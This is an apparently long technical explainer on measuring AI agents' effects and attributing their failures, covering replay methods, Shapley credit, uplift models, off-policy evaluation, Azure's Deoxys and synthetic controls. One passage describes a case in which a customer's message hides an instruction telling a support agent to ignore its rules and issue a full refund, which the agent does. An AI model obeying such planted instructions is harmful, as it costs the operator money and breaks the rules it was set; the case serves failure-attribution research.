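In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the steps responsible for failed runs without such a placebo. A language model proposed three small corrections to a step, and the step counted as responsible if any of them turned failure into success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across tests of mathematics, programming, web search and medical research. But if a run would succeed one time in five when continued from that step again, three useless corrections would produce at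 least one success 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and the method would count the step as responsible.

The 42.7% also includes many predicted outcomes. Bonagiri and colleagues executed the corrected runs only in the programming test, where the method repaired 201 of 488 failures (41.2%). In the other three tests, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. The model proposing corrections could also see the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of its corrections fell by 21 points in the web-search test but rose by 6 in the programming test. When the researchers repeated the procedure three times on the same 12 failed mathematics runs, it repaired seven, eight and six of them.

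In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restored checkpoints in systems where one agent directs several others, edited the directing agent's plan or one of its instructions, and reran the system three times. Between 17.6% and 27.5% of reruns succeeded on tasks such as finding information online, and 49.0% succeeded on mathematics problems. They also tried two methods that correct a run after it has ended, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed cases in one test set. This is some evidence that correcting a run partway through helps, but it doesn't show how often the system would have succeeded from the same checkpoint without an edit.

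Ma and colleagues treated their explanation of a failure as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeeded. On the information-finding tasks, between 29% and 67% of the explanations remained inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the web-browsing agent had no command for that and scrolled down only one screen. The original step may therefore still have caused the failure even when a rerun fails.

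Three reruns are also too few for a standard significance test. Even if the original action fails all three times and the replacement succeeds all three times, the two-sided p-value is 10%. Detecting even a large increase in the success rate, from 50% to 80%, takes about 36 reruns of each version, by the sample-size formula for holdouts. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which used at least three reruns per action, therefore takes an estimate of zero to mean that the actions were indistinguishable at that number of reruns, not that the choice had no effect.

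### Why early steps look guilty

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a customer whose message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the harmful action, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

Shah's method has the same agent redo one step, then reruns everything after it. Redoing an early step can therefore lower the failure rate even if that step didn't matter. Suppose only the second of three steps matters, and the agent gets it wrong 30% of the time. In a failed run, redoing either the first or second step reduces the failure rate from 100% to 30%, but redoing the first helps only because the agent also gets another try at the second. Redoing the third step leaves the failure rate at 100%.

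Shah therefore blames the latest step that still has a statistically significant effect when redone, which here is the second. This is the last point at which a different choice could have saved the run, but the original mistake may have come earlier. For example, if an agent makes a mistake at step two and could still correct it at step five, the rule may point to step five. With few reruns, the rule may also miss a late step that has a small effect.

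### Why live operations resist replay

Replay depends on restoring the original situation, and this can fail even in a simulation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original run, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls would fail.

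Five runs restored from the same copy always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. Saving the missing position removed every divergence. The final grades matched throughout, so the error did not affect the outcome in this experiment, which used a fixed program instead of a language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported figure for how often replays matched the original runs for any of the replay methods they examined, including the three described above from Bonagiri, Ma, Shah and their colleagues.

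Whether a replay counts as faithful also depends on what the developer compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the settings declared for the original runs, 42 replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and final grade. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were only in messages about when a login would expire. When printed output was left out of the comparison, 66 replays matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

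Two replays that matched on all three measures could still behave differently afterwards. In one case, Liu and Lu ran the same short program in two replays that had passed every check. The program logged out, then tried to add a playlist using an earlier login. This failed in one replay because the earlier login was the same as the current one, and succeeded in the other because the two logins were different.

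A live service is much harder to restore. Suppose an operator wants to know what would have happened if the agent had not restarted the checkout service at 14:05 last Tuesday. The monitoring system may have deleted the detailed measurements that the agent read. The agent's permissions may have changed, or its login may have expired. Engineers, customers and other agents were also acting at the time, and would have acted differently without the restart. Some actions can't be repeated safely. Replaying a payment, for example, could charge the customer twice. Shah's method excludes real tools with side effects. Ma and colleagues found that message logs alone did not contain enough information for replay, and that adding checkpoints took considerable engineering work. They did not test their method on long-running production systems.

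An operator can still feed the agent the recorded measurements from an incident, as researchers did when they gave Diviner past incidents to diagnose. This shows what the agent would have decided, until it asks for something the log doesn't contain, but not how the service would have responded to a different decision. To learn that, the operator could recreate the fault in a test copy of the service, although the copy may lack the traffic that made the original fault serious. If each rerun takes half an hour, running both versions 36 times would occupy the test system for 36 hours to evaluate one step. Randomising live decisions avoids these problems because nobody has to restore anything, but it can't explain an individual incident.

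### Dividing credit among several agents

Suppose one agent diagnoses incidents and another repairs them. Within thirty minutes, 40% of incidents clear with neither agent, 50% with only the diagnosing agent, 60% with only the repairing agent and 90% with both. Together the agents add 50 points. Alone, the diagnosing agent adds 10 and the repairing agent adds 20, which leaves 20 points unexplained. Removing the diagnosing agent from the pair lowers the rate by 30 points, and removing the repairing agent lowers it by 40. These drops total 70 points because they count the 20 points that require both agents twice.

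The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) applies it to pairs of language-model agents. In the example, the shares are

diagnosing agent: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points,

repairing agent: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points.

These shares add up to the full 50. A share can be negative, which *Who Gets the Reward &amp; Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) interprets as a sign that the agent lowered the system's performance. Suppose a repairing agent alone adds 20 points, a reviewer alone adds nothing, and the two together add 10. The reviewer's share is then (0 − 10)/2 = −5 points, possibly because it is blocking good repairs.

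The Shapley value divides credit among agents but doesn't predict what would happen if one were removed. An operator deciding whether to keep the diagnosing agent should use the 30-point drop that removing it would cause, not its 20-point share. The calculation also needs a result for every combination of agents. Two agents have four combinations, but ten have 1,024, so researchers usually estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which agents could be added.

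The same method can divide blame among steps. Shah tested it on an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, where each step had a 30% chance of going wrong when redone. Redoing both would reduce the failure rate from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 percentage points, so each step's correct share of the blame was 45.5 points. Shah's estimates were 44 and 45 points. This shows that the calculation works when the causes are already known, but a real agent's run has no known answer to check the estimates against.

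An agent's action may also matter partly because of how other agents respond to it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulation in which an AI recommends treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. In one simulated case, the treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10. The researchers estimated that overriding it would have given the patient an 82% chance of successful treatment.

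They then divided this effect by how it would have reached the outcome. About 45.6% came from the different choices the clinician and the AI would have made afterwards, and 54.4% came from changes in the patient's condition. Using the Shapley value, they attributed more of the first part to the AI than to the clinician. If the clinician could not have foreseen how the AI would respond, the researchers suggest assigning the clinician 73.5%, rather than all, of the blame for accepting the recommendation.

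Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed simulations, the Shapley shares of the clinician and the AI always added up to their joint effect. The separate effects measured through each participant did not, with discrepancies of up to 95%, so measuring those alone would not have worked. The clinician's share shrank as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and it reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

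These figures rely on assumptions about the unrecorded random influences on each step. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that such assumptions often fail in practice, and that different causal models can fit the same records yet disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. An operator with two agents can avoid these assumptions by randomly choosing, for each incident, whether to use both agents, either one alone, or neither. The average outcomes of these four options are enough to calculate the Shapley shares across incidents, but not for any particular incident.

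## Estimating uplift from the agent's own logs

Many operators have months of logs from an agent but never randomised its actions. Analysts can use these logs to estimate which cases the agent should act on and how a different policy would have performed. Unlike a holdout comparison, these estimates assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, and that the agent sometimes acted differently in similar cases.

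### Predicting the effect instead of the outcome

A risk model predicts how likely an alert is to persist if left alone. An uplift model predicts how much a restart would change its chance of clearing. For alerts with recorded features x, such as the error code and the load on the server, it estimates

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Marketers use uplift models to decide which customers should get an offer. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) applies them to home blood-pressure monitoring and uses the marketers' names for four kinds of people, which match the four types of alert in the earlier example. "Sure things" clear with or without a restart, "persuadables" clear only with one, "lost causes" never clear, and "sleeping dogs" clear only if the agent leaves them alone. An uplift model estimates the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs among similar alerts.

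Persuadables and lost causes both persist if left alone, so a risk model gives both a high score. Suppose the thousand alerts have three kinds of cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Clear if left alone | Clear with a restart | Extra recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk error | 150 | 10% | 12% | 3 |
| Memory leak | 300 | 60% | 85% | 75 |
| Other | 550 | 97.3% | 95.8% | −8 |

If the agent can restart only 150 services a month and picks them with a risk model, it restarts those with disk errors and gains 3 recoveries. With an uplift model, it restarts those with memory leaks instead and gains about 38.

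*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports this problem in a field experiment that sent students reminders to renew their financial aid applications. Reminding a random half would achieve half the benefit of reminding everyone. Reminding the half least likely to apply on their own would achieve less than a third of it, probably because those students were also hard to persuade. Choosing students with an uplift model would achieve about 68%.

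A simpler model did better still, at around 75%. In this model, a reminder shifts every student's log-odds of applying by the same amount, so the effect is largest for students whose chances are near 50%. For example, a shift of 0.5 raises a 50% chance to 62% but a 5% chance only to 8%.

Uplift models don't always beat risk models, because effects are harder to learn than outcomes. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared the two approaches on data from five randomised trials, ranging from job training to acupuncture. Choosing people by predicted effect was significantly better in only one, a trial of smaller school classes. A simulated uplift model, made highly accurate by access to people's actual outcomes, did better in all five. Uplift models were therefore limited by the amount and quality of the data, so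 a service with a few hundred logged alerts may be better off with a simple rule.

### Three ways to fit an uplift model

The two-model approach fits one model to the restarted alerts and another to the untouched ones, then subtracts their predictions:

τ̂(x) = μ̂<sub>1</sub>(x) − μ̂<sub>0</sub>(x).

If the agent restarted nearly every service that had a memory leak, the second model has few leaks without a restart to train on, and any errors in its predictions directly affect the difference.

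Double machine learning first removes whatever the recorded features can explain. One model, m(x), predicts the outcome from the features, and another, e(x), predicts the probability of a restart. With T equal to 1 for a restart and 0 otherwise, the analyst then looks for the effect τ(x) that best relates what is left over:

Y − m(X) ≈ τ(X) × (T − e(X)).

In the earlier example of 500 brief spikes and 500 lasting failures, a restart raises the clearance rate from 91% to 96% for spikes and from 55% to 64% for lasting failures. If the agent restarted 90% of the spikes and 10% of the lasting failures, 92.8% of the alerts that got a restart would be logged as cleared, compared with 58.6% of the rest, a gap of 34 points.

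For spikes, m is 95.5% and e is 90%. Restarted spikes cleared 0.5 points more often than predicted, and their action exceeded its prediction by 0.1, so the effect is 0.5/0.1 = 5 points. For lasting failures, m is 55.9% and e is 10%, and the same calculation gives 8.1/0.9 = 9 points. Both answers are correct. The analyst should fit m and e on one part of the log and compute the leftovers on another, because a flexible model can partly memorise the outcomes it was fitted to.

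A causal forest looks for groups of cases with different effects. Athey and colleagues describe the steps, which for alerts would be as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of logged alerts and split it repeatedly on recorded features, such as load above 80%. Choose each split so that the estimated effect differs as much as possible between the two sides, and stop when the groups become too small.
2. Repeat this for many samples. Athey and colleagues grew 3,000 such trees.
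3. For a new alert with features x, give each logged alert i a weight w<sub>i</sub>, according to how often the trees put it in the same final group as x.
4. Subtract the weighted average outcome of the untouched alerts from that of the restarted ones:

τ̂(x) = Σ<sub>T=1</sub> w<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>T=1</sub> w<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>T=0</sub> w<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>T=0</sub> w<sub>i</sub>.

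A rule called honesty keeps each alert's outcome out of the calculation of its own weight, so the forest can't form groups that look different only by chance. The formula suits randomised data like the students'. With ordinary logs, an analyst can fit the forest to the residuals as the last step of double machine learning.

Even with data on tens of thousands of students, the forest's predictions overstated the differences between them. A predicted difference of 10 points corresponded to a real one of about 5.5 to 8 points, depending on the year and the features used. Athey and colleagues therefore used the predictions mainly to rank students and measured the benefit separately.

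### Scoring an uplift model

Because a single alert's true uplift is never known, a Qini curve checks a model's ranking instead. The analyst sorts alerts from highest to lowest predicted uplift and counts, among the top k,

g(k) = R<sub>k</sub> − U<sub>k</sub> × T<sub>k</sub>/C<sub>k</sub>.

T<sub>k</sub> and C<sub>k</sub> are the numbers of restarted and untouched alerts, and R<sub>k</sub> and U<sub>k</sub> are the numbers of each that cleared. The ratio adjusts for the different sizes of the two groups. If an experiment restarts a random half of the alerts, g(k) is half the agent's gain from restarting all of the top k. The table therefore shows 2g(k), calculated from the three causes above.

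| Alerts restarted | Ranked by uplift | Ranked by risk | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 37.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 300 | 75 | 40.5 | 21 |
| 450 | 78 | 78 | 31.5 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The curve for the uplift ranking climbs steeply through the memory leaks, which include many persuadables. It is almost flat through the disk errors, which are mostly lost causes, and falls at the end, where restarts do slightly more harm than good. The Qini coefficient is the area between a model's curve and the straight line for random order. The analyst should compute it on alerts held out from training.

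The subtraction in the formula assumes that restarted and untouched alerts at the same rank are otherwise alike, which random assignment ensures. In the log of spikes and lasting failures, every ranking's curve would end at 464 − 293 = 171 extra recoveries, although the 500 restarts produced only 27. A model could then score well by ranking the least comparable alerts first.

Yang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases*, measured this problem by simulating offers to 64,000 customers, so they knew the true effects. They ranked nine uplift models by Qini score and by the true average effect among the 70% of customers each model would target. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.82 when treatment depended mildly on customers' features and 0.10 when it depended on them strongly. Two alternative scores based on averages were usually more reliable,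 but they also became less reliable when selection was strongest. An analyst can correct a score for the recorded features, but the corrected score relies on the same assumptions as the model, so it may not expose an error they share.

Another weakness of Qini scores is that they were designed for yes-or-no outcomes, while an operator may care about a numerical one, such as minutes of downtime. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) tested models on 100 simulated versions of a dataset with a numerical outcome. The more accurate of two models had the better Qini score only 52% of the time, compared with 73% for a related score based on averages. Li did not detect this gap in two other families of numerical data and could not explain it.

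A ranking also doesn't show where the agent should stop intervening. Adding 10 points to every prediction leaves the Qini curve unchanged, but an agent that acts whenever predicted uplift is positive would then act on cases it harms. In a case study of job training, Li found that models chosen by ranking scores produced decisions 14–15% worse than those from models chosen directly for decision quality. Adjusting the cut-off removed 81% of the loss from choosing by Qini score.

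### Evaluating another policy from the same log

Off-policy evaluation can estimate the clearance rate under a new policy that has never run. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, uses only the logged cases in which the agent did what the new policy π would have done, and divides each outcome by the propensity p of the logged action:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ 1[A<sub>i</sub> = π(X<sub>i</sub>)] × Y<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>.

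The bracket equals 1 when the logged action A matches the new policy's choice and 0 otherwise. If the agent responds to a certain kind of alert with a restart 80% of the time, each alert that led to a restart counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 alerts, to account for those that didn't.

Suppose the new policy restarts services with memory leaks and ignores spikes, and the log has four alerts. The last column uses a correction explained below.

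| Alert | Logged action | Propensity | Cleared | New policy | Y/p if they match | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Restart | 0.8 | Yes | Restart | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Memory leak | None | 0.2 | No | Restart | 0 | 0.80 |
| Spike | Restart | 0.5 | Yes | None | 0 | 0.90 |
| Spike | None | 0.5 | Yes | None | 2 | 1.10 |
| Average | | | | | 81% | 96% |

The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are right, but it can be very noisy. If the agent had also left the third alert alone and it had cleared, the estimate would have been 131%, which is impossible for a clearance rate.

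The doubly robust correction reduces the noise in the same way as the score that Sawarni and colleagues gave each tool call. It starts from a predicted outcome q for the new policy's action and uses the log only to correct it:

q + 1[A = π(X)] × (Y − q) / p.

The last column assumes predicted clearance rates of 80% for memory leaks after a restart and 90% for spikes left alone. The first row is then 0.8 + (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 1.05, and the second is the prediction itself, because the logged action doesn't match. If the third alert's outcome had been the opposite, this estimate would have risen only from 96% to 101%. The method gets its name because it gives the right answer on average if either the propensities or the predictions are correct.

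Inverse propensity weighting also assumes, as Lécuyer and colleagues point out, that there is no carry-over from one case to the next.

### When the agent always does the same thing

All these methods require overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of each action. Suppose 300 of 1,000 alerts carry a certain error code, and the agent always restarts the service when it sees that code. The logs then contain no case showing what would happen if the agent left those alerts alone.

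The software will probably produce an answer anyway. Inverse propensity weighting has no matches for the 300 alerts, so it counts them all as failures. If 80% of them would clear on their own, the estimate is 24 points too low. Averaging over only the matching alerts assumes that these 300 would clear as often as the rest. For these 300, the doubly robust estimate relies entirely on a prediction learned from alerts with other codes. Without further assumptions, the log limits the new policy's clearance rate only to a range 30 points wide. An analyst can find the gap before fitting a model by tabulating how often the agent took each action for each error code.

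More data of the same kind do not help. Lécuyer and colleagues started with two months of records in which Azure always waited the full ten minutes before a reboot, so they could calculate the true cost of any shorter wait. They then kept only what a later policy with shorter waits would have recorded. Their estimate of a new policy's cost was off by 9%, however many records they used.

Overlap can also exist in only one direction, since those records contain no information about waits longer than ten minutes. Pandey, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine*, fitted a curve to Azure's recovery times to account for the recoveries that reboots had cut off, so conclusions about longer waits depend on the shape of that curve.

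The problem is worse for agents based on language models, because they can write any command and may take dozens of steps. If two agents have a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, they will agree throughout a 50-step run only 0.5% of the time. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, restored coding agents' runs partway through and continued them with a different model. When the switch came early, the new model departed from the log at its first action in about three-quarters of runs, compared with 6% to 35% when the original model continued.

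Gonuguntla also tried to predict the results of switching models from each model's separate logs. The predictions missed all three actual successes and included two that did not occur. The cases are few and come from small models that solved at most 3% of tasks, but they show that logs can't be spliced together as if the environment didn't respond to the agent's actions.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a simulator on the logs and running the new agent inside it. This method needs no propensities, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on how accurate the simulator is in situations that the old agent never reached. An operator can often avoid the problem by evaluating a coarser decision, such as whether to restart, page an engineer or wait, because these choices recur many times even if the agent's exact words never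 do. If the agent also chooses among them at random in a small share of cases, as Narya did, the log will have overlap.

### Deoxys

Microsoft used double machine learning to choose repairs in its Azure cloud, through a system called Deoxys (Zhang et al., 2024). When a physical server, or node, stops responding and does not recover within a set time, Azure can reboot it in place or redeploy its virtual machines to other nodes. Rebooting is faster if the alarm was false but can waste time if the hardware is broken. Redeploying is safer but needs spare nodes.

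The old rules based this choice on the type of hardware and a few diagnostic signals. Zhang and colleagues trained Deoxys on one month of records, covering 20,218 events handled under those rules. Neural networks predicted the downtime and the action from signals such as error codes, network status and the number of virtual machines. A causal forest then used the differences between the predicted and actual values to estimate how much redeployment would lengthen or shorten the downtime. The researchers say the old rules left some randomness in the choice, which the method needs for overlap, but they don't report how much.

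Deoxys did not always follow its own estimates. In about 2.3% of cases, the predicted difference was close to zero and its confidence interval was wide, so Deoxys fell back on the old rules. In a separate test, this fallback reduced interruptions by 18.1% and left downtime about the same. Deoxys also rebooted when redeploying was predicted to save very little, to preserve spare nodes. If a node had failed more than ten times in ten days, Deoxys redeployed regardless of the prediction.

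Microsoft then tested Deoxys in a randomised experiment from February to June 2023. Nodes assigned to the old rules had 845 events, and nodes assigned to Deoxys had 802. With Deoxys, average downtime was 53% lower and the interruption rate was 49.5% lower. The experiment included only events that had outlasted the waiting time and had no clear diagnosis, about 55% of the total.

The experiment had two other groups of nodes, one that always rebooted (98 events) and one that always redeployed (106 events). Deoxys had 63% less downtime than the reboot group and 24% less than the redeploy group. We can compare all four policies by setting the old rules' downtime at 100.

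| Policy | Calculation | Downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Always reboot | 47 / 0.37 | 127 |
| Old rules | | 100 |
| Always redeploy | 47 / 0.76 | 62 |
| Deoxys | 100 − 53 | 47 |

Always redeploying would therefore have reduced downtime by about 38% without any model. Only the other 15 points of the 53% reduction came from choosing between the two actions case by case. Deoxys also saved spare nodes, and Zhang and colleagues say the extra capacity needed is the main reason Azure didn't redeploy every time.

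This split is uncertain because the groups are small. If the standard deviation of downtimes is about equal to their mean, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 50% for the reduction from always redeploying, and about 7% to 38% for Deoxys's advantage over always redeploying. Repeated failures of the same node would widen both intervals.

The experiment also raises doubt about what the model had learned from the logs. The model predicted that only about a fifth of the saving would come from redeploying where the old rules had rebooted, so always redeploying should have achieved at most a fifth of Deoxys's saving. In the experiment, it achieved almost three-quarters. The group's small size, or differences between the logged events and those in the experiment, may explain part of the discrepancy.

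None of these groups simply kept waiting, so the experiment doesn't show how much either repair helped. Some nodes were healthy and had only lost their network connection, so they might soon have come back without any repair. As future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest modeling when to act.

### Hidden confounding

Deoxys's signals reveal only part of a node's true condition, which affects its downtime. The hidden part does not bias the estimate if the old rules used only those signals, because it then had no separate influence on the action. If engineers sometimes overrode the rules after hearing about a faulty batch of disks, the hidden part would have influenced both the action and the downtime, which could bias the estimate.

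Yang and colleagues, for example, removed features from their simulated data to represent hidden confounding. But that part of the simulation assigned offers by coin flip, so the missing features could not confound anything. The models got worse at choosing customers because they had less information.

Anything an agent based on a language model read before acting may have influenced its action. If the agent saw a chat message saying that an engineer was already working on the fault, but the log includes only the error code and the load, the message may be a hidden confounder. Saving the agent's full input would let an analyst look for such influences.

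A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In a simple version, the factor is either present or absent and does not alter the effect of a restart. Then

true uplift = estimated uplift − d × c,

where d is how much more common the factor is among restarted alerts than among similar untouched ones, and c is how much the factor itself raises the chance of clearing. Suppose the log suggests an uplift of 12 points. If engineers were already working on 50% of the restarted alerts and 20% of the untouched ones, and their work raised the clearance rate by 30 points, the bias would be 0.3 × 30 = 9 points. The true uplift would be 3.

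If the operator is confident that d is at most 0.3 and c is at most 30 points, in either direction, the uplift is between 3 and 21 points, before allowing for sampling error. If d could be as high as 0.4, the uplift could be zero. The analysis can't show whether such a hidden factor exists, but recorded features can help put the size of its bias in context. For example, if leaving out the error code moves the estimate by 4 points, a hidden factor would need to cause three times as much bias to cancel the 12-point estimate.

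Sharma and Wilder tested how much bias in the effect estimates a targeting decision can tolerate. They biased the data from their five trials by removing treated people who had done well and untreated people who had done badly, up to 40% of the data. With the simulated high-accuracy model, choosing people by the biased effect estimates still produced at least as much total benefit as choosing them by risk. So an estimate that is too biased to measure uplift can still be good enough to rank cases. An operator with data from a past holdout could run the same test on that data.

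### Features recorded after the action

Adding features to a model can also create bias if the agent's action influenced them. Suppose a memory-leak alert clears whenever memory use falls, and memory use falls in 85% of cases with a restart and 60% without one. The true uplift is 25 points. Five minutes after the alert, every alert with low memory use has cleared and every alert with high memory use has not, whether or not the agent restarted the service. If the analyst includes memory use at that point as a feature, the estimated uplift is zero, because the restart's entire effect on the alert comes through memory use.

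Incident records contain many such fields, including the final severity, the confirmed cause and the number of engineers who joined. A written summary is especially risky because its author usually knew how the incident ended. If a language model turns that summary into features, the word "transient" alone may reveal that the alert cleared.

Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*, using agents that searched the web for local news to help predict who would benefit in randomised trials. They identify two ways later information can get in. The agent may retrieve a page written or edited after the trial began, or the language model that processes the text may have learned about later events during training. Filtering pages by date blocks only the first route. The researchers found no sign of leakage by the second route in tests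 on clean historical text, but they could cause it by training a model on future facts.

An operations team could run into the second problem if it describes incidents using a model trained on the company's own reviews of those incidents. The safest approach is to save the value of every feature when the agent decides, because fields such as severity and failure count may be overwritten, and analysts often can't reconstruct them later.

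## Comparisons built from other systems, earlier periods and action thresholds

When an operator switches an agent on across a whole system at once, the system's logs from then on contain no cases without the agent. An analyst can instead compare the system with others that don't have the agent, or with its own records from before the switch. If the agent acts only when a score passes a threshold, the analyst can also compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it.

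### A weighted mix of other regions

Suppose a cloud company switches on a repair agent in data-centre region A and leaves regions B, C and D without it. None of the three closely resembles A, but a mixture of them might. A synthetic control is an average of untreated systems, weighted to match the treated system's past. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to study how terrorism affected the Basque economy. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, developed it further to study a tobacco-control programme that California voters approved in 1988.

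For month t, the synthetic version of region A is

S<sub>t</sub> = w<sub>B</sub>B<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>C</sub>C<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>D</sub>D<sub>t</sub>,

where B<sub>t</sub>, C<sub>t</sub> and D<sub>t</sub> are the outcomes in the other regions. No weight can be negative, and the weights must sum to one. The outcome should be a rate, such as failed requests per million, because no average of small regions can match a large region's raw count. The analyst picks the weights that make S<sub>t</sub> as close as possible to A's actual outcomes before the launch, and may also match other features, such as the age of the servers. The estimated effect in each later month is the gap between A and S<sub>t</sub>.

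| Month | A | B | C | D | Synthetic A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 42 | +1 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 41 | −1 |
| 3 | 48 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 49 | −1 |
| 4 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 48 | +1 |
| 5 (agent on in A) | 46 | 58 | 60 | 35 | 54 | −8 |
| 6 (agent on in A) | 46 | 60 | 70 | 25 | 56 | −10 |

The best weights for the first four months are 0.5 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for D. In month 1, for example, synthetic A is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 42. After the launch, region A averages 9 fewer failures per million than synthetic A. Region A's own average rose from 45 to 46, so a before-and-after comparison would make the agent look slightly harmful.

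For California, the best mix was Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah. In 1988, Californians bought 90.1 packs of cigarettes per head, compared with 91.6 for the mix and an average of 114.2 across all 38 comparison states.

Matching on past outcomes is meant to account for causes that nobody recorded, such as ageing network hardware. If a mix has followed region A through many rises and falls, it probably shares the causes of those changes. But Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that a mix can also match by luck when the outcome is noisy and the history is short. A lucky match is more likely when there are more comparison systems to choose from. The four months in the example would be far too few in practice.

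Analysts also have to make many choices that can change the answer. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) point out in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* that the most popular R and Stata packages for the method use different default rules to decide how much weight each feature gets. When a feature has several categories, analysts usually leave one out. In one of their worked examples, leaving out a different category changed the weight on an unrelated feature from 25% to 46%. They also found in simulations that a closer match before the launch does not reliably show which version of the method is more accurate.

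### Placebo tests

Random differences between regions could also produce a gap of 9. To check, the analyst repeats the procedure for regions that never had the agent. For region B, the analyst builds a synthetic version from C and D and measures the gap in months 5 and 6. If these placebo gaps are often as large as A's, then A's gap is weak evidence that the agent had an effect.

A region that its synthetic version never matched well will probably show a large gap later too. Abadie and colleagues therefore divide the typical size of the gap after the launch by its typical size before:

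r = (root mean square gap after) / (root mean square gap before).

For region A, r is 9.1/1.0 = 9.1. Region B has a similar gap after the launch, 9.2, but its gap before the launch was already 3.0, so its r is only about 3. For regions C and D, r is 0.6 and 1.9.

The p-value is the share of all regions, including A, whose r is at least as large as A's. Here it is one in four, or 25%. With three comparison regions it cannot be smaller, even if the agent eliminates every failure. An operator would need at least 19 comparison regions to reach 5%. The California study had 38 comparison states, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/39, or 2.6%. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviews 31 applications of the method and finds that small datasets are very common.

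The p-value is also exact only if the company chose region A at random. Companies more often choose a region because it has an enthusiastic team or a lot of trouble. When there are few regions, Abadie and colleagues suggest pretending instead that the agent started in an earlier month, when no gap should appear.

### Trends and forecasts

Simpler methods use the same data with different assumptions. Difference-in-differences subtracts the average change in the other regions from the change in region A. The average for B, C and D rose by 8, from 43.3 to 51.3, while A rose by 1, so the estimated effect is 1 − 8 = −7. An interrupted time series uses only A's history. A straight line fitted to the first four months rises by 2.6 a month and predicts 51.5 and 54.1 for the next two.

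| Method | Predicted average for A without the agent | Estimated effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 45 | +1 | A's average would have stayed the same |
| Interrupted time series | 52.8 | −6.8 | A's trend would have continued |
| Difference-in-differences | 53 | −7 | A would have changed as much as the other regions' average |
| Synthetic control | 55 | −9 | The mix that matched A before would have kept matching |

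Difference-in-differences allows region A to be permanently better or worse than the others. It fails if A reacts differently to a shared event, such as when a holiday surge causes twice as many extra failures there. Abadie shows that synthetic control can handle such differences if the weighted mix of other regions reproduces A's past well. An analyst can check whether the regions moved in parallel before the launch, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

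An interrupted time series doesn't require another region for comparison, and Abadie considers such methods effective for large effects that appear quickly. Over longer periods, other events also affect the outcome. The method also works less well when an intervention is introduced gradually, such as when an agent gets permission for one more kind of repair each month, because the series then has no clear break.

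Google's CausalImpact software produces a more elaborate forecast of what would have happened without the change. According to tianpan.co's *Why AI Features Break A/B Testing*, it uses data from before the launch to estimate how the outcome moves with other measurements, then uses those measurements to predict the outcome after the launch. It also estimates the forecast's uncertainty. The method assumes that the change does not affect those measurements and that their relationship with the outcome would otherwise have stayed the same.

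An operations agent can easily violate the second assumption. Suppose failures per million normally equal 0.8 times the percentage of processor capacity in use. The agent moves work elsewhere, which lowers processor use from 70% to 60% and failures from 56 to 48. A forecast based on processor use predicts 0.8 × 60 = 48 failures without the agent, so the estimated effect is zero. The number of customer requests would be a better predictor, if the agent can't influence it.

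### Airbnb's predicted counterfactual

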